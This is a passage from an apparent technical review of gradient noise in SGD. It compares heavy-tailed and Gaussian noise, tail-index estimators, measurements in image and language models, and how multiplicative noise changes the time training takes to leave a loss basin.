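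### Power-law tails with finite variance

A direct argument avoids both the continuous process and the assumption of infinite variance. One step of SGD moves the parameters by η times the noise, apart from the gradient term, which is close to zero near the minimum. The step leaves the basin if the noise exceeds r/η in the direction of the nearest edge. If P(|ξ| > x) = x^(−α) for large x, this happens with probability (r/η)^(−α), so the mean number of steps is about

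(r/η)^α

This also holds when α is above 2. With α = 3, the noise has finite variance, but the number of steps to exit still grows only as η^(−3).

Wang and Rhee (2026), in *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems*, prove this for SGD in any number of dimensions and for every tail index above 1. Let H(x) be the probability that the length of the noise vector exceeds x, and let τ be the number of steps before exit. As η goes to zero,

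C · H(1/η) · τ

approaches an exponential random variable with mean 1. The constant C describes the geometry. For a round basin of radius r it equals r^(−α). If the distance to the edge depends on the direction, C is the average of that distance to the power −α, taken over the directions in which very large noise points. The result therefore gives the size of the exit time as well as its power.

The theorem assumes that the noise vectors are drawn independently, though a function of the current parameters may rescale them. The process is near the minimum when the jump that causes the exit occurs, so only the noise at the minimum affects C. If the noise is zero there, the theorem does not apply.

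Probabilists call this pattern of exit the principle of a single big jump. With α = 3, r = 1 and η = 0.01, a single step covers the whole distance with probability 10⁻⁶. A step that covers half the distance is eight times as likely, but a second one has to follow within about 100 steps, before the gradient has undone the first. The chance of such a pair starting at a given step is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, less than a hundredth of the chance of one full jump. Under Gaussian noise, by contrast, an exit is more likely to come from many small steps than from one large one. Clipping, which caps the size of an update, can make a single jump too short, so that an exit requires several in quick succession.

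Simulations agree with the predicted power of the learning rate η. Wang and Rhee ran SGD on a one-dimensional loss with added noise of tail index 1.2, starting from a minimum 0.64 from the nearest edge. The average exit time over 20 runs at each learning rate followed η^(−1.2). *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (Wang, Oh and Rhee, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with four minima. SGD with light-tailed noise never left the basin where it started, but with heavy-tailed noise and no clipping, it moved among all four minima and spent more time at the wide ones. The researchers chose the noise in both studies, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show whether real gradient noise has such tails.

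### When jumping overtakes climbing

When gradient noise has a finite variance and a power-law tail, training can leave a basin either by climbing the barrier, as the Kramers law describes, or by making a large jump. To a first approximation, the two exit rates add. *Lévy noise drives an exponential acceleration in transition rates within metastable systems* (2025) extends the Kramers formula by adding a jump rate that does not depend on the strength of the Gaussian noise. In its simulations, the Gaussian and Lévy noise also reinforce each other, so the sum is not exact.

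To compare the routes, write the Kramers exponent 2ΔL/σ² as V/η. Since σ² is ηs²/B, V equals 2ΔL·B/s², a measure of barrier height that does not depend on the learning rate. Leaving out all constants, the chance of an exit per step is about exp(−V/η) by climbing and (r/η)^(−α) by jumping. Jumping dominates if

V > αη · log(r/η)

With α = 3, η = 0.01 and r = 1, large enough jumps occur about once in a million steps, and the threshold for the barrier height V is about 0.14. When V is below this threshold, training usually climbs out before a large enough jump occurs, so the heavy tail makes little difference to the mean exit time. The threshold tends to zero with the learning rate, so jumps eventually become the main cause of exit for any fixed barrier, however low.

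The next table follows a basin with V = 0.2 as the learning rate falls.

| Learning rate η | Steps to climb out | Steps to jump out (α = 3, r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 22,000 | 125,000 |
| 0.01 | 490 million | 1 million |
| 0.005 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 8 million |
| 0.0025 | 6 × 10³⁴ | 64 million |

At η = 0.02, the Gaussian model gives roughly the right exit time. At η = 0.005, it overstates the exit time by a factor of about 30 billion. Lowering the learning rate still lengthens the exit time, but each halving multiplies it by 8, whereas the Kramers law predicts a factor of at least hundreds of millions for the halving from 0.01 to 0.005. In a run of a million steps at η = 0.005, the chance of a jump out of the basin is about 12 per cent.

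Several constants are missing from this comparison:

- **The Kramers factor and the unit of time.** The Kramers law gives a rate per unit of model time, and each unit contains 1/η steps. If the factor A is 1, the climbing rate per step is η·exp(−V/η), and the threshold at η = 0.01 falls from 0.14 to 0.09.
- **The frequency of large noise.** The example sets P(|ξ| > x) to exactly x^(−3). If large values are a thousand times rarer, the threshold rises by about 0.07.
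- **The shape of the basin.** The constant C can be much smaller than r^(−α) if few of the large noise vectors point towards a near edge.

The threshold depends on the logarithm of each of these, so even large errors in them change it only moderately. They affect the exit time much more, since a jump rate a thousand times lower makes the wait a thousand times longer.

Larger minibatches also make jumps more likely to be the main exit route. Increasing the batch from 1 to 100 examples multiplies V by 100, which raises climbing's exponential factor to the hundredth power. With α = 3, the same change makes a large enough jump only 10,000 times rarer. Both kinds of exit become slower, and jumps account for almost all of the remaining risk. Reducing ordinary noise can therefore make the Kramers law predict exit times less accurately, even though it makes training safer.

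### Tails between Gaussian and power law

Many distributions have heavier tails than a Gaussian but lighter tails than any power law. A common family, the Weibull type, has P(|ξ| > x) ≈ exp(−x^β), where a smaller β means a heavier tail. In *First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps*, Imkeller, Pavlyukevich and Wetzel (2007) study exits from the interval (−1, 1) under Lévy noise whose jumps have such tails. They find that the exit behaviour changes at β = 1.

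To leave the interval, jumps of sizes x₁, x₂ and so on must add up to about 1/ε. The probability of a particular combination is roughly exp(−Σxᵢ^β), so the cheapest combination has the smallest sum Σxᵢ^β. When β is below 1, one jump that covers the whole distance gives the smallest sum, and the logarithm of the mean exit time grows as ε^(−β). When β is above 1, several equal jumps are cheaper. The logarithm then grows as

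ε^(−1) · |log ε|^(1−1/β)

up to a constant that depends on β. The barrier height is absent from both leading terms. This remains true even for β above 2, where the jumps have lighter tails than a Gaussian.

That result does not carry over to SGD. In the model of Imkeller and colleagues, lowering ε shrinks the jumps without changing how many occur per unit of time, whereas lowering the learning rate in SGD shrinks each step and fits more steps into a unit of model time. Imkeller and colleagues point out that Gaussian-type exits return when jumps become smaller and more frequent together in this way, provided that the average of exp(c|ξ|) is finite for every c. Tails with β above 1 meet this condition. The exit time is then exponential in 1/η again, but the constant in the exponent depends on the whole distribution of the noise, not only on its variance.

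For β below 1 that average is infinite, and a single jump remains the easiest way out at small learning rates. The exit time is then about exp((r/η)^β) steps, which grows faster than any power of 1/η but more slowly than exp(V/η), so this noise also invalidates a guarantee based on the Kramers law. Jumping becomes faster than climbing when V exceeds r^β · η^(1−β). With β = 0.5, r = 1 and η = 0.01, this threshold is 0.1, close to the 0.14 for a power law with α = 3.

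At practical learning rates, a Weibull tail can be more dangerous than a power-law tail. With β = 0.5 and η = 0.01, a jump large enough to cause an exit arrives about once in 22,000 steps, compared with once in a million for the power law x^(−3). At η = 0.001, the power law produces such jumps more often, once in a billion steps compared with once in 5 × 10¹³ for the Weibull tail. The exit time at a given learning rate depends on how often the noise reaches r/η, not on the shape of the tail far beyond that size. This threshold is 100 at η = 0.01 and 1,000 at η = 0.001.

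## What measurements say about gradient noise

Researchers seldom count the rare gradient noise values that could carry training out of a basin in one jump. They usually collect noise from a limited number of minibatches, then estimate a tail index or compare a histogram with a Gaussian. Their conclusions have ranged from infinite variance to Gaussian noise, partly because they have sampled different quantities.

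### How to estimate a tail index

Bruce Hill's 1975 estimator uses only the largest values in a sample. Take the j largest sizes, x₁ to xⱼ, and let u be the next largest. The estimate is

α̂ = j / Σ log(xᵢ/u)

Hill's formula requires independent draws and a power law for sizes above u, but no assumption about smaller values. Its relative error is about 1/√j, or 10 per cent for 100 values. However, it also returns a number when there is no power law. For a large Gaussian sample, it gives about 5 for the largest tenth of the values and about 9 for the largest hundredth. A researcher therefore has to check that the estimate stabilises as u rises, which takes a lot of data.

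Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided older estimators such as Hill's because these can fail on α-stable data. They used one that depends on how the size of a sum grows with the number of terms:

1/α̂ = (mean of log|Y| − mean of log|X|) / log n

Here X is a single draw and Y is the sum of n draws. For α-stable noise, Y is n^(1/α) times as wide as X, so the formula recovers α even when the noise scale is unknown. Şimşekli and colleagues confirmed that the formula was very accurate on synthetic α-stable data.

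This log-moment estimator assumes independent draws from a single symmetric α-stable distribution. It gives extreme values no special weight, so it can be badly wrong about the tail of other distributions. For example, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has finite variance and a tail index of 3, but the estimator gives about 1.75 with sums of 100 draws and about 1.85 with sums of 10,000. An estimate somewhat below 2 is therefore compatible with finite variance.

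### The first estimates

Şimşekli and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes). They also trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (100 classes). The networks had between several thousand and tens of millions of parameters. They used plain SGD with minibatches of 500 and a learning rate of 0.1, except in experiments that varied these settings.

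Every 100 steps, the researchers divided the training set into minibatches and computed the noise vector of each one. They pooled the coordinates of all the vectors into one sample and applied the log-moment estimator. On CIFAR10, α̂ was between 1.1 and 1.2 for the fully connected networks and between 1.0 and 1.1 for versions of AlexNet large enough to perform well. On MNIST, larger networks had smaller estimates. Larger minibatches did not raise α̂, as would be expected if the noise were α-stable. Noise with finite variance should look more Gaussian as the minibatch grows.

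The estimates had a variance of around 0.001, which was this low mostly because the networks had so many parameters. CIFAR10's 50,000 training images make 100 minibatches of 500, and each minibatch gives one noise vector. For a network with a million parameters, those vectors contain 100 million numbers but are only 100 draws of the gradient noise.

A longer version of the study, which contains the exit-time argument described earlier, corrected a histogram from the 2019 paper. The histogram compared the lengths of AlexNet's noise vectors with those of Gaussian vectors, but it had mistakenly combined noise from all of training. In the corrected version, the noise resembled a Gaussian at the first step and developed a long tail by the last. Şimşekli and colleagues therefore accepted that the noise can be Gaussian at the start of training when the network and the minibatches are large.

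They also tested the α-stable assumption, which implies that sums of two or three draws should give the same α̂ as single draws, and accepted a difference of up to about 0.05. All networks trained on MNIST passed when tested as a whole, but some trained on CIFAR10 narrowly failed. In CIFAR10 networks with 256 units per layer, the noise in some hidden layers was very far from α-stable even when the noise across the whole network looked α-stable.

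### Pooling parameters with different noise levels

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2021), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, objected that the pooled sample mixes two kinds of variation. Exit times depend on how the gradient changes from one minibatch to the next, but the pooled sample also includes differences between parameters, some of which have much noisier gradients than others at every step. When Xie and colleagues followed a single parameter across minibatches, its noise looked Gaussian.

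Pooling gradient noise across parameters can make Gaussian noise look heavy-tailed. Suppose every parameter has Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for 99 per cent of parameters and 10 for the rest. The pooled sample has a standard deviation of 1.41, and about one value in 200 is more than five standard deviations from zero, compared with one in 1.7 million for a single Gaussian.

With a wider range of noise levels, the pool can have a power-law tail. If the share of parameters with a noise level above s falls as s^(−1.5), the pooled tail has α = 1.5 up to the highest noise level in the network. But no parameter ever jumps, so the exit time is still exponential.

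The log-moment estimator can give a low value even when the pool has no long tail. Suppose that parameters with different noise levels are well mixed within each sum, and let ρ be the root-mean-square noise level divided by the geometric mean. For independent Gaussian noise, the formula then gives approximately

1/α̂ = 1/2 + log ρ / log n

If half of the parameters have 1,000 times less noise than the other half, perhaps because they belong to units that are almost always inactive, then ρ is about 22. Şimşekli and colleagues set n close to the square root of the sample size, so n is about 10,000 for a million parameters and 100 minibatches. With these values of ρ and n, α̂ is about 1.2, the same as some of their estimates for CIFAR10.

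Correlations between parameters push the estimate down further. In a fully connected layer, the gradient of each weight is the product of an input to the layer and an error signal at the unit the weight feeds. When the inputs cannot be negative, one training example pushes all of a unit's incoming weights in the same direction. If n numbers were all equal, their sum would be n times as large as each one, and α̂ would be exactly 1. Real gradients are only partly aligned, but this still biases the estimate downward.

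The pooling objection also explains why minibatch size made no difference. A larger minibatch shrinks every parameter's Gaussian noise by the same factor, so ρ stays the same and α̂ hardly changes. The later stability test does not rule out the objection either. Adding Gaussian noise from two minibatches multiplies each parameter's noise level by √2, so if the test adds values that belong to the same parameter, a pool of unequal Gaussians keeps its shape and passes.

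Panigrahi, Somani and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, projected noise vectors onto random directions and applied standard tests for a Gaussian distribution. For minibatches of 256 or more, a Gaussian described the noise best, at least early in training, across several datasets and architectures. A random projection adds up many coordinates, so it can hide a heavy tail that only a few parameters have. But if every coordinate had independent α-stable noise with the same α, as the 2019 model assumes, the projection would have the same heavy tail. The result therefore counts against that model in the settings they tested.

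Xie, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, used formal statistical tests and found that gradients usually had power-law tails across parameters, but that the noise across minibatches usually did not. This is good evidence that the values of α̂ close to 1 mainly reflected differences between parameters.

### Fitting each parameter separately

Battash and Lindenbaum (2023), in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, defended the α-stable noise model but accepted the objection to pooling. They examined the noise in each parameter separately across many minibatches. They also used trained networks, because the 2021 study had examined a network with random initial weights, where exit from a minimum is not yet relevant.

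They used three ResNet image-recognition models and BERT, an early language model that they trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. For 150 randomly chosen parameters in each network, they fitted a Gaussian, an α-stable distribution with one α for the whole network, and an α-stable distribution with a separate α for each parameter. The table gives the average squared error of each fit. The errors are best compared within a row.

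| Network | Minibatch size | Gaussian | α-stable, one α for all | α-stable, separate α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 400 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| ResNet34 | 400 | 1.58 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| ResNet50 | 400 | 1.42 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| BERT | 8 | 2.15 | 1.98 | 0.71 |
| BERT | 32 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Battash and Lindenbaum found that an α-stable distribution with a separate α for each parameter fit best in every case. With one α for the whole network, as in the 2019 model, the distribution fit worse than the Gaussian for all three ResNets and only slightly better for BERT. They also estimated α for 100 parameters in each of five networks, and the values varied widely. Their results support non-Gaussian noise in individual parameters, but not the common tail index that started the dispute.

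These fits are weaker evidence about the tail itself. The α-stable family includes the Gaussian and has one more parameter, so it should normally fit at least as well. Squared error also depends almost entirely on the centre of the distribution. A 5 per cent error in the histogram bin at the peak adds as much squared error as 50 per cent errors in 10,000 bins where the density is a thousandth of the peak. A sharply peaked distribution with finite variance, such as Student's t with three or more degrees of freedom, might have fitted just as well, but the comparison did not include one.

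The two BERT rows suggest that averaging makes the noise more Gaussian. With minibatches of 8, the Gaussian's error was three times that of the α-stable fit with separate values of α, but with minibatches of 32 it was only twice as large. The choice of parameters is another weakness for exit times, because the heaviest tail determines the exit time at low noise, and a sample of 150 parameters could easily miss a heavy-tailed group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the network.

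### Language models and rare tokens

Language models provide more persuasive evidence of unusually large gradients. In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2020) measured the length of the noise vector across minibatches. The lengths clustered around a typical value for a ResNet trained on photographs, but had a long upper tail for BERT. Zhang and colleagues argued that heavy-tailed noise explains why language models train better with gradient clipping or Adam than with plain SGD.

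Measuring the length of each noise vector avoids pooling parameters, since each minibatch contributes one number. The shape of the histogram still depends on how the noise is spread across directions. If Gaussian noise is equally strong in 100 million directions, the standard deviation of its length is less than 0.01 per cent of the mean. If nearly all of the noise lies in one direction, the standard deviation is about 75 per cent of the mean, and the histogram is visibly skewed. A wide histogram can therefore come from anisotropic Gaussian noise. Only the rate at which the largest lengths become rarer can distinguish that case from a power law.

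Rare tokens are one likely source of large gradients. A token is a word or piece of a word, and language models keep a separate row of parameters for each one. A rare token's row receives a large gradient mainly when the token appears. Suppose a token makes up one in 100 million tokens of text and a minibatch holds 262,144 tokens. The token then appears in about one minibatch in 380. If each occurrence adds the same amount to the gradient of the token's row, a single occurrence puts that gradient nearly 20 standard deviations from its mean. Gaussian noise would essentially never produce such a value.

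The tail is still lighter than a power law in this simple model. If occurrences of a rare token are independent, two appear in the same minibatch about once in 290,000 minibatches, and three about once in 330 million. Each extra occurrence reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. Multiple occurrences are more common in real text, because a document that contains a rare word once often repeats it. A large gradient for one token also moves mainly that token's row, so it causes an exit only if the basin has an edge nearby in that direction.

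Pooling the gradient noise of different words can also produce a power law, because word frequencies vary so widely. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the number of words with a frequency above f is proportional to 1/f. If every occurrence contributes a gradient of similar size, the noise level of a word's row is proportional to √f. The number of rows with a noise level above s then falls as s^(−2). Pooling all the rows would therefore give a tail index close to 2 even if the noise in each row had a light tail.

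Later work weakened the link between heavy-tailed noise and Adam's success. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the link by raising the minibatch size up to the entire training set, which removes gradient noise. Adam's advantage over gradient descent did not shrink, and Adam made better use of the larger minibatches. They concluded that noise is not the main factor and suggested sign descent as a possible explanation. Sign descent moves every parameter by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction.

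In *Heavy-tailed class imbalance and why Adam outperforms gradient descent on language models*, Kunstner, Milligan and colleagues (2024) traced much of Adam's advantage over gradient descent to rare words. Gradient descent reduces the loss on rare words much more slowly than on common ones, while Adam is less sensitive to frequency. They reproduced the effect in image models and linear models with similarly unequal class frequencies. "Heavy-tailed" here describes how often words occur, not the gradient noise. Unequal frequencies slow gradient descent even without noise, so Adam's advantage on language is poor evidence about the tails of the noise.

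### Measurements from 2026

Recent studies have measured gradient noise in current kinds of language model, but their samples remain small. In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, on C4, a large collection of web text. They trained for 10,000 steps on minibatches of 512 sequences with 512 tokens each. Before training began, they plotted the quantiles of the noise in randomly chosen single parameters against those of a Gaussian, and the measured values departed from the Gaussian line.

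The pooling objection does not apply to these plots because they follow single parameters, so they are fair evidence that some of the noise is not Gaussian even with large minibatches. They do not establish a power law, because a token that appears only rarely would bend the plot in the same way. They also show the noise in a network with random weights, whereas an exit time depends on the noise near a minimum.

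Yu and colleagues estimated the tail index during training by applying the log-moment estimator to gradients from "several mini-batches" at each checkpoint. That is too few to estimate the tail of a single parameter. Pooling many parameters would give a large enough sample, but would bring back the problem of unequal noise levels. The evidence for heavy tails in nanoGPT therefore comes mostly from the shape of the single-parameter plots, which does not give a reliable value of α.

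Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, studied fine-tuning, a later stage of a language model's development. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. At step 2,500 of 5,000, they measured the length of the difference between each minibatch gradient and the average gradient over the training set.

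The histogram had a long upper tail. Sahin and colleagues compared it by eye with a synthetic histogram with infinite variance and took the resemblance as a sign of heavy tails. A fitted α with an error range would be a better test. Each minibatch held only four of the 4,957 training questions, so one pass over the data supplies about 1,240 separate minibatches. Even if the histogram included all of them, only about a dozen values would fall in the top 1 per cent.

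A mixture of easy and hard questions could produce a similar shape. By step 2,500 the model had seen the equivalent of two full passes through the data, and after fine-tuning it answered about nine in ten test questions correctly. Questions that a model answers confidently and correctly give almost no gradient, while the few others give large ones. Suppose that 5 per cent of questions give a gradient of size 1 and the rest give none. About 81 per cent of minibatches of four then contain no hard question, 17 per cent contain one and 1.4 per cent contain two. The resulting histogram has a tall peak near zero and a long tail to the right, but no value can exceed that of a minibatch with four hard questions.

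Both studies also found that the size of the noise changed with the state of training, so a sample that combined several checkpoints would mix noise levels in another way. Neither study needed to establish infinite variance, because their theorems assume that the average of |ξ|^p is finite for some p between 1 and 2, where ξ is the noise. This condition allows infinite variance, but Gaussian noise also satisfies it.

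The evidence supports only the claim that gradient noise in language models often has more large values than a Gaussian of the same variance. Later work has nevertheless treated heavy tails in these models as settled. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problem*, call heavy-tailed gradient noise "ubiquitous in modern machine learning" and cite the nanoGPT experiment and both Kunstner papers in support. The evidence for heavy tails is weaker in image models, and even Yu and colleagues describe the noise in computer vision as typically more concentrated.

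### What a few thousand minibatches can show

Measurements across minibatches give good reason to reject the 2019 model, in which every parameter has α-stable noise with an index near 1. Power-law noise with finite variance could still be present, because tests with realistic sample sizes can easily miss it.

Suppose the noise of a single example follows Student's t with three degrees of freedom, and each minibatch averages 256 examples. A sample of 1,000 minibatches contains an average of 0.2 values beyond five standard deviations, so about four samples in five contain none and could well pass as Gaussian. But a run of a million steps would contain about 200 values that large, compared with fewer than one under Gaussian noise.

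Counting how often large gradient noise occurs takes very large samples. If the noise never exceeds some threshold in 3,000 minibatches, a researcher can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it does so less than once in 1,000 steps. A run of a million steps could still exceed the threshold up to 1,000 times.

Extrapolating from smaller values is more efficient, but it requires assuming that the power law continues far beyond the data, and the estimate is rough even if it does. Suppose that the largest tenth of 1,000 values follows a power law and that Hill's formula gives α̂ = 3, with a 95 per cent range for α of about 2.4 to 3.6. Noise 46 times as large as the smallest value in that top tenth has a probability of one in a million if α = 3, but the probability could be anywhere from one in 10 million to one in 100,000 across the range for α. The expected number of such events in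 a run of a million steps could therefore be anywhere between 0.1 and 10. If each one carried training out of its basin, the data would not be enough to tell whether an exit was unlikely or almost certain.

A researcher could avoid extrapolation by computing a million minibatch gradients at one checkpoint. For the nanoGPT experiment, that would take about as much computation as 100 complete training runs. Measuring the gradients of single sequences would not reduce the computation, because under a power law, a jump that occurs once in a million minibatches of 512 sequences comes from a single sequence that occurs about once in 512 million.

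Fine-tuning on a small dataset is much easier to check. A developer could compute the gradient for each of the 4,957 questions in OpenBookQA at a given checkpoint. Those gradients and the rule for drawing minibatches determine the exact distribution of the noise at that checkpoint, including its largest possible value.

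## Noise that grows with the loss

Knowing the exact noise distribution at one checkpoint is not enough to predict the exit time, because the noise changes as the parameters move. If the noise grows with the loss or with the distance from the minimum, training can leave a basin far sooner than the Kramers law predicts, even when the noise at every point is Gaussian. Physicists call such noise multiplicative, as opposed to additive noise, which has the same size everywhere.

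### How repeated amplification produces a power law

Near a minimum at zero, one step of SGD on a single parameter x has the form

x′ = Mx + q

where M and q are random and change at every step. The multiplier M depends on the curvature of the loss on the current minibatch, and q is additive noise. M usually shrinks x, but a minibatch with unusual curvature can enlarge it, and a run of such minibatches multiplies the distance again and again.

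Harry Kesten worked out the consequence in 1973. If the average of log|M| is negative and |M| sometimes exceeds 1, then under mild conditions the long-run distribution of x has a power-law tail. Its index solves

E|M|^α = 1

Neither M nor q needs a heavy tail for x to have one. Suppose M doubles x with probability 1/9 and halves it with probability 8/9. Since (1/9)·2³ + (8/9)·(1/2)³ = 1, the tail index is 3. The number of doublings minus the number of halvings is a random walk that drifts downward, and the chance that it ever rises n above its start is 1/8ⁿ. Each doubling of the distance therefore divides the probability by 8, as in a power law with α = 3.

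Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020) apply the theorem to SGD in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*. Their simplest case is linear regression with one parameter x, one input u and one example per step, which gives M = 1 − ηu². When u² is larger than 2/η, the step overshoots the minimum and x tends to end up further from it than before. With η = 0.5 and a standard Gaussian input, this happens in about 5 per cent of steps. The average of |M|² is 0.75 and the average of |M|³ is 1.06, so α is slightly below 3. The exact solution is about 2.90, and a fit to 10 million simulated steps gave 2.95 ± 0.06. Even with that much data, a statistical test could not rule out a log-normal distribution, which has a lighter tail than any power law.

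The tail index here describes the parameters, not the gradient noise. A variant of the example makes the noise exactly Gaussian at every point. Let the loss be x²/2 and the gradient noise 10xZ₁ + Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard Gaussians. At the minimum, the noise has a standard deviation of 1. At x = 1, it is still Gaussian, but about ten times as large. For small learning rates, Kesten's condition gives

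α ≈ 1 + 2/(100η)

The table shows the mean number of steps, calculated in continuous time, before x first reaches a distance of 1 from the minimum. The last column assumes that the noise is the same size everywhere as it is at the minimum.

| Learning rate η | Tail index of x | Steps to exit | Steps to exit with constant noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 54,000 | 2 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 0.005 | 5 | 10 million | 9 × 10⁸⁷ |
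| 0.0025 | 9 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 9 × 10¹⁷⁴ |

A developer who measured the noise only at the minimum would find that it was exactly Gaussian and would overestimate the exit time by a factor of about 10⁴⁰ at η = 0.01. At that learning rate, doubling the width of the basin multiplies the exit time by only about 8. Under the Kramers law, it would raise the exponential factor in the exit time to the fourth power.

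Lowering the learning rate η still helps much more than it does under heavy-tailed gradient noise. In the Lévy exit law, α doesn't depend on η, but here it rises roughly in proportion to 1/η, so the exit time remains exponential in 1/η.

### Learning rate, batch size and dimension

Hodgkinson and Mahoney also prove a more general result, which covers some non-convex losses and optimisers other than SGD. If an update brings distant points closer together on average but has some chance of moving them all further apart, the tail of the long-run distribution lies between two power laws. They argue informally that larger learning rates and smaller minibatches make the tail heavier.

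Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, prove this for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. As long as α is at least 1, it strictly falls as the learning rate or the variance of the inputs rises, and it strictly rises with the minibatch size B. It also falls as the number of parameters d grows. If each input has variance v, the parameters have infinite variance once the learning rate reaches

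η = 2B / (v(d + B + 1))

With 100 parameters and v = 1, the threshold is about 0.02 for minibatches of one example and 0.33 for minibatches of 20. Gradient descent without noise would be stable up to η = 2. Noise can therefore produce very heavy tails at learning rates that look safe if we consider only the curvature of the average loss.

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues ran simulations that agree with the predicted trends. They also found low values of α in trained neural networks. However, they treated all the weights in a layer as draws from one distribution, so the objection to pooling applies to those estimates.

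Raj, Barsbey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* that the proofs concern online SGD, in which new data arrive at every step. Gaussian inputs also have no upper limit, so at any learning rate some examples produce steps that overshoot the minimum. If every possible step shrinks the distance to the minimum and q has a light tail, the parameters have a light tail too.

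Hodgkinson and Mahoney tested a network with four hidden units on a dataset of 4,898 wines, for about 2.5 million steps per setting. They estimated the tail index of the lengths of the parameter updates. It fell from 5.99 to 2.97 as the minibatch shrank from ten examples to one, but only from 4.12 to 2.97 as the learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.025. In the Gaussian example above, the same change in learning rate would reduce α − 1 by a factor of 25. Part of the measured tail may come from a few unusual wines with large gradients. Changing the learning rate rescales all updates by the same factor, so it would not affect that part of the tail.

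In another experiment, Hodgkinson and Mahoney ran gradient descent for a million steps on a one-dimensional loss with many basins. Gaussian noise that grew with the slope readily moved the parameter between basins, as did additive noise with α = 3. With strong multiplicative noise, exits from a basin seemed to depend more on its width than on its height, though they have no proof of this.

### The logarithmic barrier

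When a network is trained with squared error, we should expect the noise to grow with the loss, because the gradient for each example is proportional to the network's error on it. *Power-Law Escape Rate of SGD* (Mori, Ziyin and colleagues, 2022) derives an exit law from this relationship. The derivation is easiest to follow with one parameter. Let δ be the network's error on one example and g the derivative of its output with respect to the parameter. The loss L is the average of δ²/2, and the gradient for one example is δg.

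Near a minimum, these gradients average to about zero, so their variance is about the average of δ²g². If the size of the error is unrelated to the size of the derivative, this equals the average of δ², which is 2L, times the average of g². The average of g² is roughly the curvature h at the minimum. The noise level of training is then

σ²(x) = 2ηhL(x)/B

When the noise varies, each small rise dL adds 2dL/σ² to the Kramers exponent, with σ² taken at that point, so the exponent becomes

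∫ 2dL/σ² = (B/ηh) ∫ dL/L = (B/ηh) · log(L₁/L₀)

where L₀ is the loss at the minimum and L₁ the loss at the pass. The exit time is therefore proportional to

(L₁/L₀)^(B/ηh)

apart from slower-varying factors. Mori and colleagues reach the same result by switching to a clock that runs at a speed proportional to the loss. On that clock, training follows ordinary Langevin dynamics with constant noise, but on the landscape log L instead of L.

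The next table compares this factor with the one from the Kramers law, using the noise level at the minimum and B/ηh = 10.

| L₁/L₀ | Kramers factor with noise measured at the minimum | Factor with noise proportional to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 10³⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 10⁴³⁰ | 10²⁰ |

The two laws agree when the barrier is low compared with the loss at the minimum, and differ enormously when it is high. The loss at the minimum also matters. With the same B/ηh, a barrier of 0.1 above a loss of 0.1 gives a factor of about 1,000, while the same barrier above a loss of 0.001 gives about 10²⁰. At a loss of exactly zero there is no noise, so training never leaves the minimum.

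Calling this a power law can mislead because the power contains B/η, so halving the learning rate squares the factor, as in the Kramers law. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes that the Arrhenius analogy "breaks down" for SGD because of multiplicative noise. The analogy does fail for the height of the barrier, but the exit time is still exponential in 1/η. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the power of the loss ratio next to Lévy jumps, but only the jumps make the exit time polynomial in 1/η. *Large Deviations Analysis For Regret Minimizing Stochastic Approximation Algorithms* (2024) supports this distinction by proving exponential exit behaviour for a broader class of noise than additive Gaussian noise.

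Ersoy and Wiesner found a straight line when they plotted the logarithm of the escape time against B/η. This result is equally compatible with both laws because, as they note, the logarithmic correction leaves the relationship linear. An experiment could distinguish the laws by holding B/η and the curvature fixed while varying the ratio of the losses.

### Experiments and assumptions

Mori and colleagues measured the noise in a fully connected network and a convolutional network, both trained on images with squared error. The total noise variance was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but not early in training. They attribute the early lack of proportionality to changes in the derivatives g.

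They then tested the exit law on a network with ten hidden units that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. After 100,000 steps of training, the loss had settled at about 0.035. They continued training with minibatches of 10 and recorded how long the loss took to first exceed various multiples of that value, averaged over 100 runs. The time grew as a power of the multiple, as predicted.

With several parameters, the predicted power is B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2, where n is the number of directions with substantial curvature. In the experiment, h was 95.6, and n = 9 gave the best match, predicting powers of about 7 at η = 0.01 and 3.5 at η = 0.015. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the network had no clear boundary between steep and flat directions, which makes n uncertain. Another count gave n = 12.7, which would lower the two powers to about 5.1 and 1.6. The experiment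 also measured how long the loss took to reach a threshold, not whether training crossed a pass into another basin.

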